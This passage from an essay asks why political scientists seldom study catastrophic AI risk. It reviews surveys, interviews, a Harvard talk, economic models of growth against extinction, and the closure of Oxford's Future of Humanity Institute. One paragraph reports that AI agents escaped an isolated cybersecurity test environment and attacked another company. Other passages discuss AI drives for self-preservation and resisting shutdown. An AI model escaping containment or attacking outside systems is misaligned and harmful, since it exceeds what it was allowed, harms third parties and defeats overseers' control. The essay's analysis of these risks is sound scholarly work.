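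The respondents knew their own subject well but much less about AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the classic argument about loss of control. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters describe correlations, however, and many individuals fit neither. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that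 technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both, which is a reasonable position.

Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference was larger on another question, where 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

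Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who already worry about AI risk have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly.

Self-selection could also produce the link even if knowledge and worry had nothing to do with each other. Suppose a researcher invites 1,200 people to take a survey. Half of them know the terms, and half of each group is worried. People who are both knowledgeable and worried are keen to reply, while those who know the arguments and have dismissed them mostly delete the email:

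| Group | Invited | Response rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the terms, worried | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Know the terms, not worried | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Don't know the terms, worried | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Don't know the terms, not worried | 300 | 10% | 30 |

Among those who reply, 80% of the knowledgeable people are worried, compared with 50% of the others. The researcher would see a strong link between knowledge and worry that doesn't exist among the people invited. These response rates are invented, but the overall rate of about 11% is close to Field's.

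This concern is more than theoretical because Field recruited most of its safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers made up about 9% of those who gave their occupation. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.27. They also naturally knew their own field's vocabulary. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations above everyone else's, the difference between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of about −0.24, even if knowing the term made no difference within either group. The size of that familiarity gap is an assumption, but fewer than a dozen people could account for the whole published correlation.

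People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents could not explain instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. A political scientist who has read about coups and arms races might likewise find the idea familiar without knowing the term.

Field's survey included a small experiment that tests the unfamiliarity explanation more directly. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. The texts included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention AGI. Readers liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we might expect some change,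 though reading for less than five minutes is a weak treatment. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a very large effect.

### An evening at Harvard

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares studied a longer attempt at persuasion. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

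The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the averages. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer. Of the others, 29 moved up and six moved down. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

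| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which fits the unfamiliarity explanation. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the arguments. Some might have come from spending an hour in a room full of worried people, or from guessing what the speaker hoped to see on the second form. Anonymous polling makes the second possibility less likely but does not rule it out. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk, co-wrote the study and was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. A stronger design would randomly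 assign people to hear Soares, a well-prepared sceptic, or a lecture on an unrelated topic.

The audience was very unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, though the Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised its estimates. Few of the 89 people were scholars. Nine were graduate students, professional students or postdoctoral researchers, and eight were faculty members or academic researchers. Even if all 17 had been political scientists, we could learn little about the discipline from them.

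Before the talk, people who knew a lot about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who knew little, which counts against Field's finding. But people who had read nothing about AI risk and still came to a talk with that title were probably already worried, which could hide a link between knowledge and concern. Selection can also create such a link, so neither sample can settle whether knowledge leads to concern.

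Well-informed people also disagree a great deal, which is the best reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains most of the disagreement. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament exchanged arguments for months, and their views barely moved closer together. Unfamiliarity more convincingly explains why people have no opinion on the subject or have never considered working on it.

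### Science fiction and suspicion

Interviews can show why people reject an argument or don't engage with it. In February and March 2022, Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most were doctoral students in their fifth or sixth year. The invitations did not mention risk from advanced AI, so these interviewees were less self-selected than the people in Field's survey. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 39% of AI alignment. Gates explained the main arguments and often argued back. That drew out people's reasoning, though people may give politer answers to an interviewer who openly believes in the danger than to a neutral one.

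The account closest to political science comes from dvd (2026), a pseudonymous instructor of global politics at an American public university. The instructor summarized undergraduates' views in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI. The summary describes a rough consensus rather than a count, but it is still useful because the students had attended lectures and done readings on AI risk before they discussed it.

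In both accounts, people associated the danger with science fiction. Müller and Bostrom had already written in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people either ignore superintelligence or treat it as science fiction. Gates's interviewees were tired of hearing about the *Terminator* films and said the real situation was nothing like them. An instructor who replied to dvd had assigned a detailed AI takeover scenario, which many students found unbelievable, although some accepted the arguments for existential risk.

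People who call long-term AI risk "science fiction" can hold quite different opinions. Some may know the idea only from films, but dvd's students had a specific objection. They thought AI has no desires and does nothing until someone types a prompt, so it cannot resist being shut down. They also discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses people as raw material, and objected that any highly capable system would understand that nobody wanted this.

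That is a reasonable point about understanding, but the classic argument is about motivation. A system could understand what people meant and still do something else because its training rewarded something else. The students' response to a real case also fits badly with their argument. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The students were unimpressed because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. A reader pointed out that if a capable AI can be relied on to understand what people mean, it should have understood that the test did not include attacking another company.

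The students also doubted that AI companies meant what they said. As dvd summarizes their view, "They wouldn't build it if they think it's going to kill everyone." Some suspected the companies of talking about rogue AI to draw attention away from job losses or to avoid liability, much as a carmaker might blame faulty brakes on a rogue car. Their distrust resembles that of AlgorithmWatch and other critics, and reading more about alignment would probably not dispel it.

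The students' argument about sincerity is weaker than it looks, because a company could sincerely fear extinction and still join the race to build superintelligent AI. Suppose it believes that the technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, no matter who builds it, and that a rival will build it anyway. The company then faces much the same danger whether it stops or continues, but it makes more money if it continues. One reader argued that the race resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does. In reply, dvd said that a serious model would need to include each side's private uncertainty. Political scientists have plenty of practice with such models, so the question of sincerity, which the students gave as a reason to dismiss the subject, is a good one for them to research.

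### Distance

Many of Gates's interviewees thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Some expected it in 50 to 200 years, some later, and some never. Most had not thought about AI 50 years ahead, which Gates attributes to a lack of incentives. Some said researchers could not predict how future systems would fail until they were closer to building them. Gates sympathised with this argument on the assumption that AGI is centuries away, because people in the 1950s could hardly have prepared for problems with deep learning.

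Gates finished the interviews before the release of ChatGPT. People who said they were not interested because AGI was far away should have become more interested as their forecasts moved earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059 when asked in 2022, and by 2042 when asked in 2024. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe also rose from 2023 to 2024. This fits the idea that distance was a real reason for some researchers. But 42% of Field's respondents still agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

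Some people may not notice AI's progress. The students in dvd's classes had used chatbots since shortly after ChatGPT appeared but saw little improvement, because an early version could already do most of what they wanted. They expected AI to improve as phones do, with a new version every year and little change in daily use. Several readers suggested that the students had given the chatbots harder tasks as they moved from school to university, so AI seemed to fail about as often as before. A political scientist who mainly uses AI to tidy prose could also miss the progress, while one who uses it to write statistical code would be more likely to notice.

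The same students were very worried about AI in the near future because they feared it would take the jobs they wanted. Some said they expected to starve as a result. They wanted a pause in which companies would delay using AI so that workers could adapt, but they were much less interested in stopping the training of more capable systems.

### Other people's problems and missing methods

Some interviewees told Gates that the danger was not their area, or that they were not at the forefront of AI, though they had all published at leading AI conferences. A scholar of legislatures can feel even more easily that AI catastrophe is someone else's responsibility. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, points out that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch of the subject and are not automatically experts in its safety. That is true, but it leaves open whose job it is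 to study the danger. A computer scientist may regard an arms race as a political problem, while a political scientist waits for computer scientists to say whether the technology is possible.

Other interviewees found the subject too undefined to work on. They wanted a specific problem, an example in present systems, or some idea of what kind of AGI people would build. Gates reports the view that the field was pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers had not yet agreed on its questions. This objection seems easier to overcome than distrust, because a good paper with a clear question can serve as a model for others.

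Field uses the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI safety, which helps to explain why some presentations of the subject work better than others. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach imagine very advanced systems and reason backwards, using thought experiments about situations that no present system could produce. Gates and Collin Burns also tested which AI safety readings were compelling to machine-learning researchers. According to Field's summary of Gates's findings, the researchers preferred technical material written for people like them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical texts.

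The equivalent for political scientists would probably be a paper by a political scientist that starts from a familiar problem, such as how states verify arms agreements. Nobody has tested this, but researchers easily could by giving some political science doctoral students such a paper and others a chapter by Bostrom, then asking them all whether they could imagine a dissertation on the subject. Their answers would be more useful here than their estimates of the probability of extinction.

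### Agreement that leads nowhere

People who accept the arguments often change very little about what they study. Several of Gates's interviewees said they would be willing to work on long-term safety now that someone had explained it, but most were not very interested in changing fields. One had tried such work and found it depressing without a community of colleagues. Changing fields late in a doctorate is difficult, and the participants in the Georgetown exchange disagreed about whether students could choose an important topic without hurting their chances on the job market.

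Larger surveys show a similar gap between what researchers think and what they work on. In AI Impacts' latest sample, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, and 77% of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But only a small minority of AI researchers work on these risks. People can support research without wanting to do it themselves, so persuading scholars that a danger is real may do little to increase the amount of research on it.

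Isolation makes the problem worse for junior researchers. In 2021, a doctoral student in machine learning at a London university told an acquaintance that he expected AI to kill him and that nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, which made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. A year later he had left the doctorate and felt better, though he still held the same view of AI. The acquaintance wrote this down from memory and wondered at the time whether lockdown loneliness was partly to blame. Another doctoral student, replying to dvd, described trying to talk to fellow students about the pace of AI progress and getting laughed at.

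An international relations doctoral candidate, the only doctoral student in the field in this evidence, also replied to dvd. The candidate largely agreed with dvd's description of undergraduates and recalled that advanced students in an earlier discussion had worried constantly about chatbots making things up. The reply describes the students' views more than the candidate's own.

Counting publications on AI risk will miss people like the student in London. A political scientist who thinks AI may end civilisation but writes about coalition governments would be counted the same way as a colleague who thinks the idea is absurd. Researchers could tell them apart with an anonymous survey of doctoral students, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they have considered working on AI risk, and what stopped them.

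## How researchers have tried to study long-horizon questions

Some of the machine-learning researchers Gates interviewed said they could not work on long-term safety because nobody had given them a well-defined problem. Other scholars have tried to define one. Some run forecasting tournaments in which people estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but most avoid that question. They study how governments treat the future in general, apply existing theories to AI systems that nobody has built, or work out what follows from invented numbers. A few scholars instead set up research centres where they depended less on their disciplines' approval.

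### Voters, disasters and pensions

Governments regularly make decisions about the distant future, so political scientists can use ordinary data to study how they do it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined American records of natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though, by the researchers' estimate, each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

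This supports Drezner's complaint that voters ignore prevention, but it may not apply to AI. Floods are familiar, and people can see relief payments arrive. Preventing an AI catastrophe might mean restricting companies instead of spending money, and nobody knows how voters would judge a president who did that.

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs compared the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to understand why governments sometimes accept costs now for later gains. Pensions suit this question because a government can either pay today's pensioners out of today's taxes or raise contributions now to build a fund for pensions decades later. Jacobs identified three obstacles to building a fund. Politicians may lose votes, nobody can be sure that the long-term benefits will arrive, and organised interests may find it easier to push the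 cost onto someone else than to pay it themselves.

This argument suggests that uncertainty is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for pensions. Actuaries can estimate quite well how many 70-year-olds there will be in 30 years, because those people are already alive, but no minister can get a comparable estimate of the danger from AI. AI companies also have plenty of money to spend on shifting the cost of safety onto others. A political scientist could test this by comparing bills on AI risk across countries and identifying which obstacle stopped each one.

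Both studies were easy for the discipline to accept because neither required believing a claim about superintelligence. For the same reason, neither provides evidence about how big the danger is.

### Representing people who do not exist yet

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed research bodies inside government to study long-term trends, citizens' assemblies concerned only with the future, and "posterity impact statements" similar to the environmental reports that many governments require before a large project. Their most ambitious proposal was a legislative chamber to represent future generations.

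The difficulty with such a chamber is that the people it represents cannot vote anyone out. Giving members seats for life would free them from the next election, but it would also give lobbyists more reason to capture them. A lobbyist who wins over a legislator with a four-year term gets at most four years of favourable votes before someone has to approve the legislator again. With a lifetime seat, it could be 30 years. This matters a great deal for AI because the companies that a chamber would most need to restrain are among the richest in the world. Choosing members by lot for a single short term would make capture less profitable, though inexperienced members might then rely heavily on their staff.

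Abolition may be a bigger threat to the proposed chamber than capture. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later. Wales has had a similar commissioner since a 2015 law. Political scientists could do an ordinary comparative study of why one survived longer than the other. That study could not establish what future people want, so the chamber's members would have to guess.

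### Old theories and new machines

Dafoe tried to make advanced AI a subject for existing theories. He sorts the extreme risks into four clusters:

- Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, for example if workers lose the bargaining power that helped to support democracy.
- War between great powers, including a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can manage.
- Failures to control AI systems, which he compares with failures to control armies and corporations.
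- The erosion of values through competition, when anyone who protects something worthwhile falls behind those who don't.

A company racing its competitors may cut corners on safety because it would lose if it were careful. Dafoe points out that the same pressure applies to anything that conflicts with competitive advantage, such as privacy or equality. Competition can produce these outcomes even if nobody wants them. Political scientists call this a collective action problem and have studied it in fisheries, arms races and tax competition.

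Dafoe also looks at AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, as an information technology, like printing, and as an intelligence technology that can make decisions. Each view comes with its own reference class, the set of past cases from which to draw lessons. The first view leads to fairly specific expectations. Past general purpose technologies made economies grow, but they also shifted wealth and power, and people who expected to lose sometimes resisted, with results that ranged from minor regulatory protections to revolutions. Most of these technologies had both military and peaceful uses that were hard to separate, which made arms control difficult.

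The choice of reference class affects the conclusion. Electricity cannot make plans, so a scholar who relies on comparing AI to it will probably find little reason to fear loss of control. The intelligence lens is closer to what worries people about superintelligence, but it has the fewest useful precedents. Dafoe says readers should treat his claims as hypotheses. He recommends work on "scalable governance", meaning solutions to current problems that would still help with more extreme ones.

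Researchers can also use historical cases to test whether a proposed solution is realistic. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe wrote a report on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The plan failed, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. People who want a similar arrangement for AI can at least learn what blocked the earlier one.

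*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state lost its authority. They examine the effects on individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies, and elections and other ways for citizens to influence the state.

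One of their examples shows why political scientists' knowledge of bureaucracy is useful here. A government introduced an AI system to detect tax fraud. The system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department had no clear process for following up, and the fraud continued. Anyone who predicts that AGI will quickly make a state all-powerful has to explain how it would overcome problems like this. One possible answer is that an AGI could run the whole department.

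A question about legitimacy needs even less forecasting. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They point out that the people building the most advanced systems are openly trying to create it. A democracy can debate whether to permit an attempt before anyone knows whether it will succeed, as it does with many medical experiments.

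Other researchers leave AGI out of their analysis. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people worse at responding to one, but would not itself destroy humanity. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead countries to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for risk factors in the way existing AI changes relations among states, companies and citizens. They argue that even a mistaken belief in a race with China could be dangerous if it led governments to neglect safety or stop cooperating.

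Scholars could study that belief with speeches, budgets and interviews. However, almost any social problem can count as a risk factor. Polarisation plausibly makes governments worse at handling emergencies, but so do corruption and low pay for civil servants. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify plausible routes from present AI to catastrophe but do not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. Without such estimates, the concept of a risk factor is little help in choosing what to work on.

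The political scientist Henry Farrell also starts from present systems in "AI as Governance", an article for the *Annual Review of Political Science*. According to *Can political science contribute to the AI discourse?*, from the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Farrell describes governance as a way of processing information and coordinating people. Markets, democracies and bureaucracies all work with simplified pictures of society. A price, for instance, reduces what millions of people want to a single number. AI is another technology for producing such pictures, so it could change how societies govern themselves. The podcast contrasts this with economists' usual view of AI as an input into production.

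Sears's article on existential threats shows that a paper on extinction can pass peer review in international relations. But it covers such threats in general, so a referee who doubted the danger from AI could still accept the argument because of nuclear weapons.

### A model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. He supposes that an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% Americans are used to, but that each year of using it also brings a small chance δ that everyone dies. People have to decide how long to use it.

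In Jones's model, how long people should keep using an AI that raises growth but might kill them depends on how much they value staying alive compared with consuming more. Estimates for the United States put the value of preventing one death at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Jones calls this ratio v and shows that people should keep using the AI until v equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, they should stop when v reaches 10.

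The ratio v rises as people get richer, because another dollar does less for them while their lives remain as precious as before. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number γ. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption today is 1. The benefit a person gets from consuming c each year is then

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where 0 represents being dead. Jones chose the 7 so that v equals 6 today. For this function v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth that takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%. People should therefore accept a 4% risk of extinction to become 57% richer, and then stop.

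Small changes in the assumptions produce very different advice, so reasonable people could disagree completely about what to do. If γ is 1, the value of extra consumption falls more slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target for v falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, and people should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

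Some AI enthusiasts expect growth so fast that scarcity practically disappears. In a second version of the model, Jones supposes that AI immediately delivers infinite consumption but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With γ at 2, u is already 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring u most of the way to 7 without AI, and at Jones's discount rate this halves the acceptable risk to one in 14.

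Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. If the AI also lowers the yearly death rate from other causes from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises from 7% to about 30%. Jones explains that deaths from cancer and deaths from an AI catastrophe are measured in the same units, so people can trade one for the other without the diminishing returns that apply to consumption.

In Jones's model, a lower discount rate gives more weight to the future. If AI brings no medical benefit, this reduces the acceptable risk of extinction to about 3%, because more future value is at stake. With the medical benefit, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. Many longtermists would not expect this result, and it is a reason to doubt the model's assumptions. One assumption is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain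 death of 10% of the population. Many people disagree, and Jones says that rejecting this assumption could lead to more cautious answers.

### The politics the model leaves out

In Jones's model, a single planner chooses for everyone, although his formulas imply that people would disagree. The table applies the formulas to three people with different levels of consumption, again with γ at 2, growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, on the assumption that AI makes everyone's consumption grow at the same rate.

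| Consumption compared with the average | Value of a year of life (v) | Preferred time using the AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 11.5 years | 11% |
| Average | 6 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| Double | 13 | None | 0% |

All three face the same AI and the same risk of extinction, so at most one of them can get what they want. Political scientists could study how a society should settle such a disagreement. They could also study why the richest countries are building the most advanced AI, even though, according to the model, their citizens have the least reason to gamble. A likely answer is that the companies receive much of the gain while everyone shares the risk, and each company expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

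Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and he leaves aside how anyone could shut AI down. His model therefore gives no evidence that AI is dangerous, but it does show which assumptions matter. Someone who wants to continue AI development at a 10% risk of extinction has to argue that extra consumption stays unusually valuable as people get richer, or that AI will make people live much longer.

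A model this explicit is also easy to check, whereas readers can rarely pinpoint a mistake in a verbal argument about superintelligence. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, extended the model to decisions about pausing AI. In August 2025 its author announced that the code contained an error, and that results from the corrected code supported a pause under some assumptions.

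### Why economists had an easier start

The American Economic Association published Jones's paper within about a year, in *American Economic Review: Insights*, as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). It is hard to think of a comparable article on extinction from AI in a leading general journal of political science. Part of the explanation is that economists already had methods for valuing a reduced risk of death, and models of growth that could handle machines producing ideas. In 2015, the *American Economic Review* had published an article by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on how to choose which catastrophes to avert. Jones only had to combine familiar tools, so a referee could judge the paper without knowing anything about AI safety.

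Economists are also used to learning from models whose numbers they don't take literally. If a paper's main parameter was invented, a referee in a field that expects causal identification might reject it, while a growth theorist would ask whether changing the parameter changes the conclusion. Economists also circulate working papers long before journals accept them, which helps when a subject moves quickly. Jones's reputation probably helped too, and a doctoral student who submitted the same model might have had a harder time.

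Yet economists were not clearly first. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a formal model of teams racing to build AI, in which each team gains speed by neglecting safety. They found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's progress. None of them worked in an economics department. Dafoe's research agenda and Sears's article also came out before Jones's working paper. Economists did have an earlier route for getting the subject into a journal that most of their colleagues respect.

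In another working paper, published in 2025, Jones asked how much societies should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. He concluded that even a purely selfish calculation suggests they spend too little. His earlier figures show why. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, two and a half times what an average American consumes in a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out scenarios that combine extinction risk with economic growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal proposed an agenda of nine "grand challenges" for the economics of transformative AI, including safety, growth, income distribution and the concentration of decision-making power.

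Political scientists could copy much of this. Many of them are trained in game theory, and their discipline accepted models of nuclear deterrence without any nuclear exchange to study. A model of whether two states would keep a promise to pause AI would need invented numbers, but Jones's model needed them too.

### Which journals took the work

The outlets differ more than the quality of the arguments would suggest:

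| Work | Subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Voters and disaster prevention | *American Political Science Review* |
| Jacobs | Governments and long-term investment | Book, Cambridge University Press |
| Sears | Existential threats and security | *Journal of Global Security Studies* |
| Dafoe | Extreme risks and the governance of AI | *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* |
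| Farrell | AI as a form of governance | *Annual Review of Political Science* |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Present AI as a risk factor | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society |
| Bullock and colleagues | AGI and free societies | Online preprint |
| Lazar and Pascal | Whether to permit the pursuit of AGI | Policy brief, Harvard's Ash Center |
| Jones | Growth and extinction risk | *American Economic Review: Insights* |

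Of the two articles in general political science journals, one is about how voters respond to disasters and the other is about AI as a way of organising society. Neither is mainly about extinction, which Sears wrote about in a more specialised journal. The work on AGI appeared in preprints and policy briefs. These few prominent cases, like any low count of publications, cannot show whether journals rejected work on the most extreme scenarios or researchers never submitted it.

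Students have an easier route in psychology, where they can run experiments that their own departments recognise. Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose research topics, recommends studying how people think about existential risk. In *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, Maier listed researchers already doing so in 2022, including doctoral candidates at Princeton and Northwestern.

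### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom instead tried to protect researchers from the pressures of their disciplines. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's researchers did not have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways. Bostrom looked for people willing to work on questions that had no clear method yet.

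The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) only gradually gained the freedom to choose its own research. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI at first had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they felt strong pressure to produce papers other academics would recognise. They produced 40 journal papers in less than two years. They also took on work outside their main interests to bring in money, including a project for the reinsurance company Amlin on whether insurers' reliance on the same risk models could cause a crisis.

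Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) fame and more money. Elon Musk gave £1 million for research on AI in 2015, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had received. FHI grew to about 40 staff, with research on AI safety, biological risks and the ethics of future populations. It also paid for doctoral scholarships at Oxford in subjects from law to zoology. The scholarships were a sensible compromise, because students could do unusual research and still earn a degree in an established field.

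From 2013, FHI's researchers helped make AI safety a subject that computer scientists published on at their own conferences. Its staff gave evidence to British parliamentary committees, and many of its former members now work in AI companies, governments and think tanks. But in 2020 the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

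### Competing accounts of the closure

Most former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a philanthropist offered to pay to expand FHI's COVID-19 forecasts, including hiring outside software engineers, but getting the university to accept the money was so difficult that the expansion never happened. The Oxford Times reported a complaint about "a pressure to conform".

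Other insiders think FHI was partly to blame for this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that its uncooperativeness constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, said in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg himself admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics. These admissions are more persuasive than the complaints about Oxford, because they come from people with little reason to take the university's side.

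Outsiders have suggested that scandal led Oxford to close Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported longtermist causes, was exposed as a fraud in late 2022. In January 2023 a 1996 email surfaced in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised and repudiated it. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* speculates that Bankman-Fried's disgrace affected the university's attitude, but offers no evidence. The scandals cannot explain the hiring freeze, which began in 2020. One or both could have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts, but Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing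 to do with the closure.

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side because Oxford has said very little. According to Ough, the university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. In its public statement, it said only that it regularly reviews how to organise research, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to be interviewed.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions, belonged to the same faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was still operating when Ough wrote in November 2024, so bureaucracy alone did not close every such institute. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the underlying problem was that philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could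 improve the world.

If Bowerman is right, philanthropic money may have made the problem worse. When FHI was poor, it had to produce work that other academics respected. Large unrestricted grants let it stop doing so, but it still depended on those academics for permission to hire.

### Leaving the university, or staying

Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. In 2021, before FHI closed, the team left Oxford to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to avoid the restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. As a non-profit, GovAI can hire people with unusual backgrounds and respond quickly to new events, but it cannot award doctorates or appoint professors of political science. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind, so the discipline's best-known specialist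 on the subject was no longer training its doctoral students.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge shows that a university can also accommodate this work. Its founders in 2012 included Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director. In 2023 Cambridge grouped it with two other centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Eminent founders or a better relationship with the university may have helped, but two universities are too few to tell which mattered.

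Centres like these rarely offer a career. FHI used contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered to extend about 30% of them. He defends this as a way to take chances on unproven people. But for a young political scientist, it meant spending two years on reports and policy work, then applying to departments that mainly count journal articles. Someone with a private income or an offer from an AI company could take that risk more easily than someone who wanted to become a professor.

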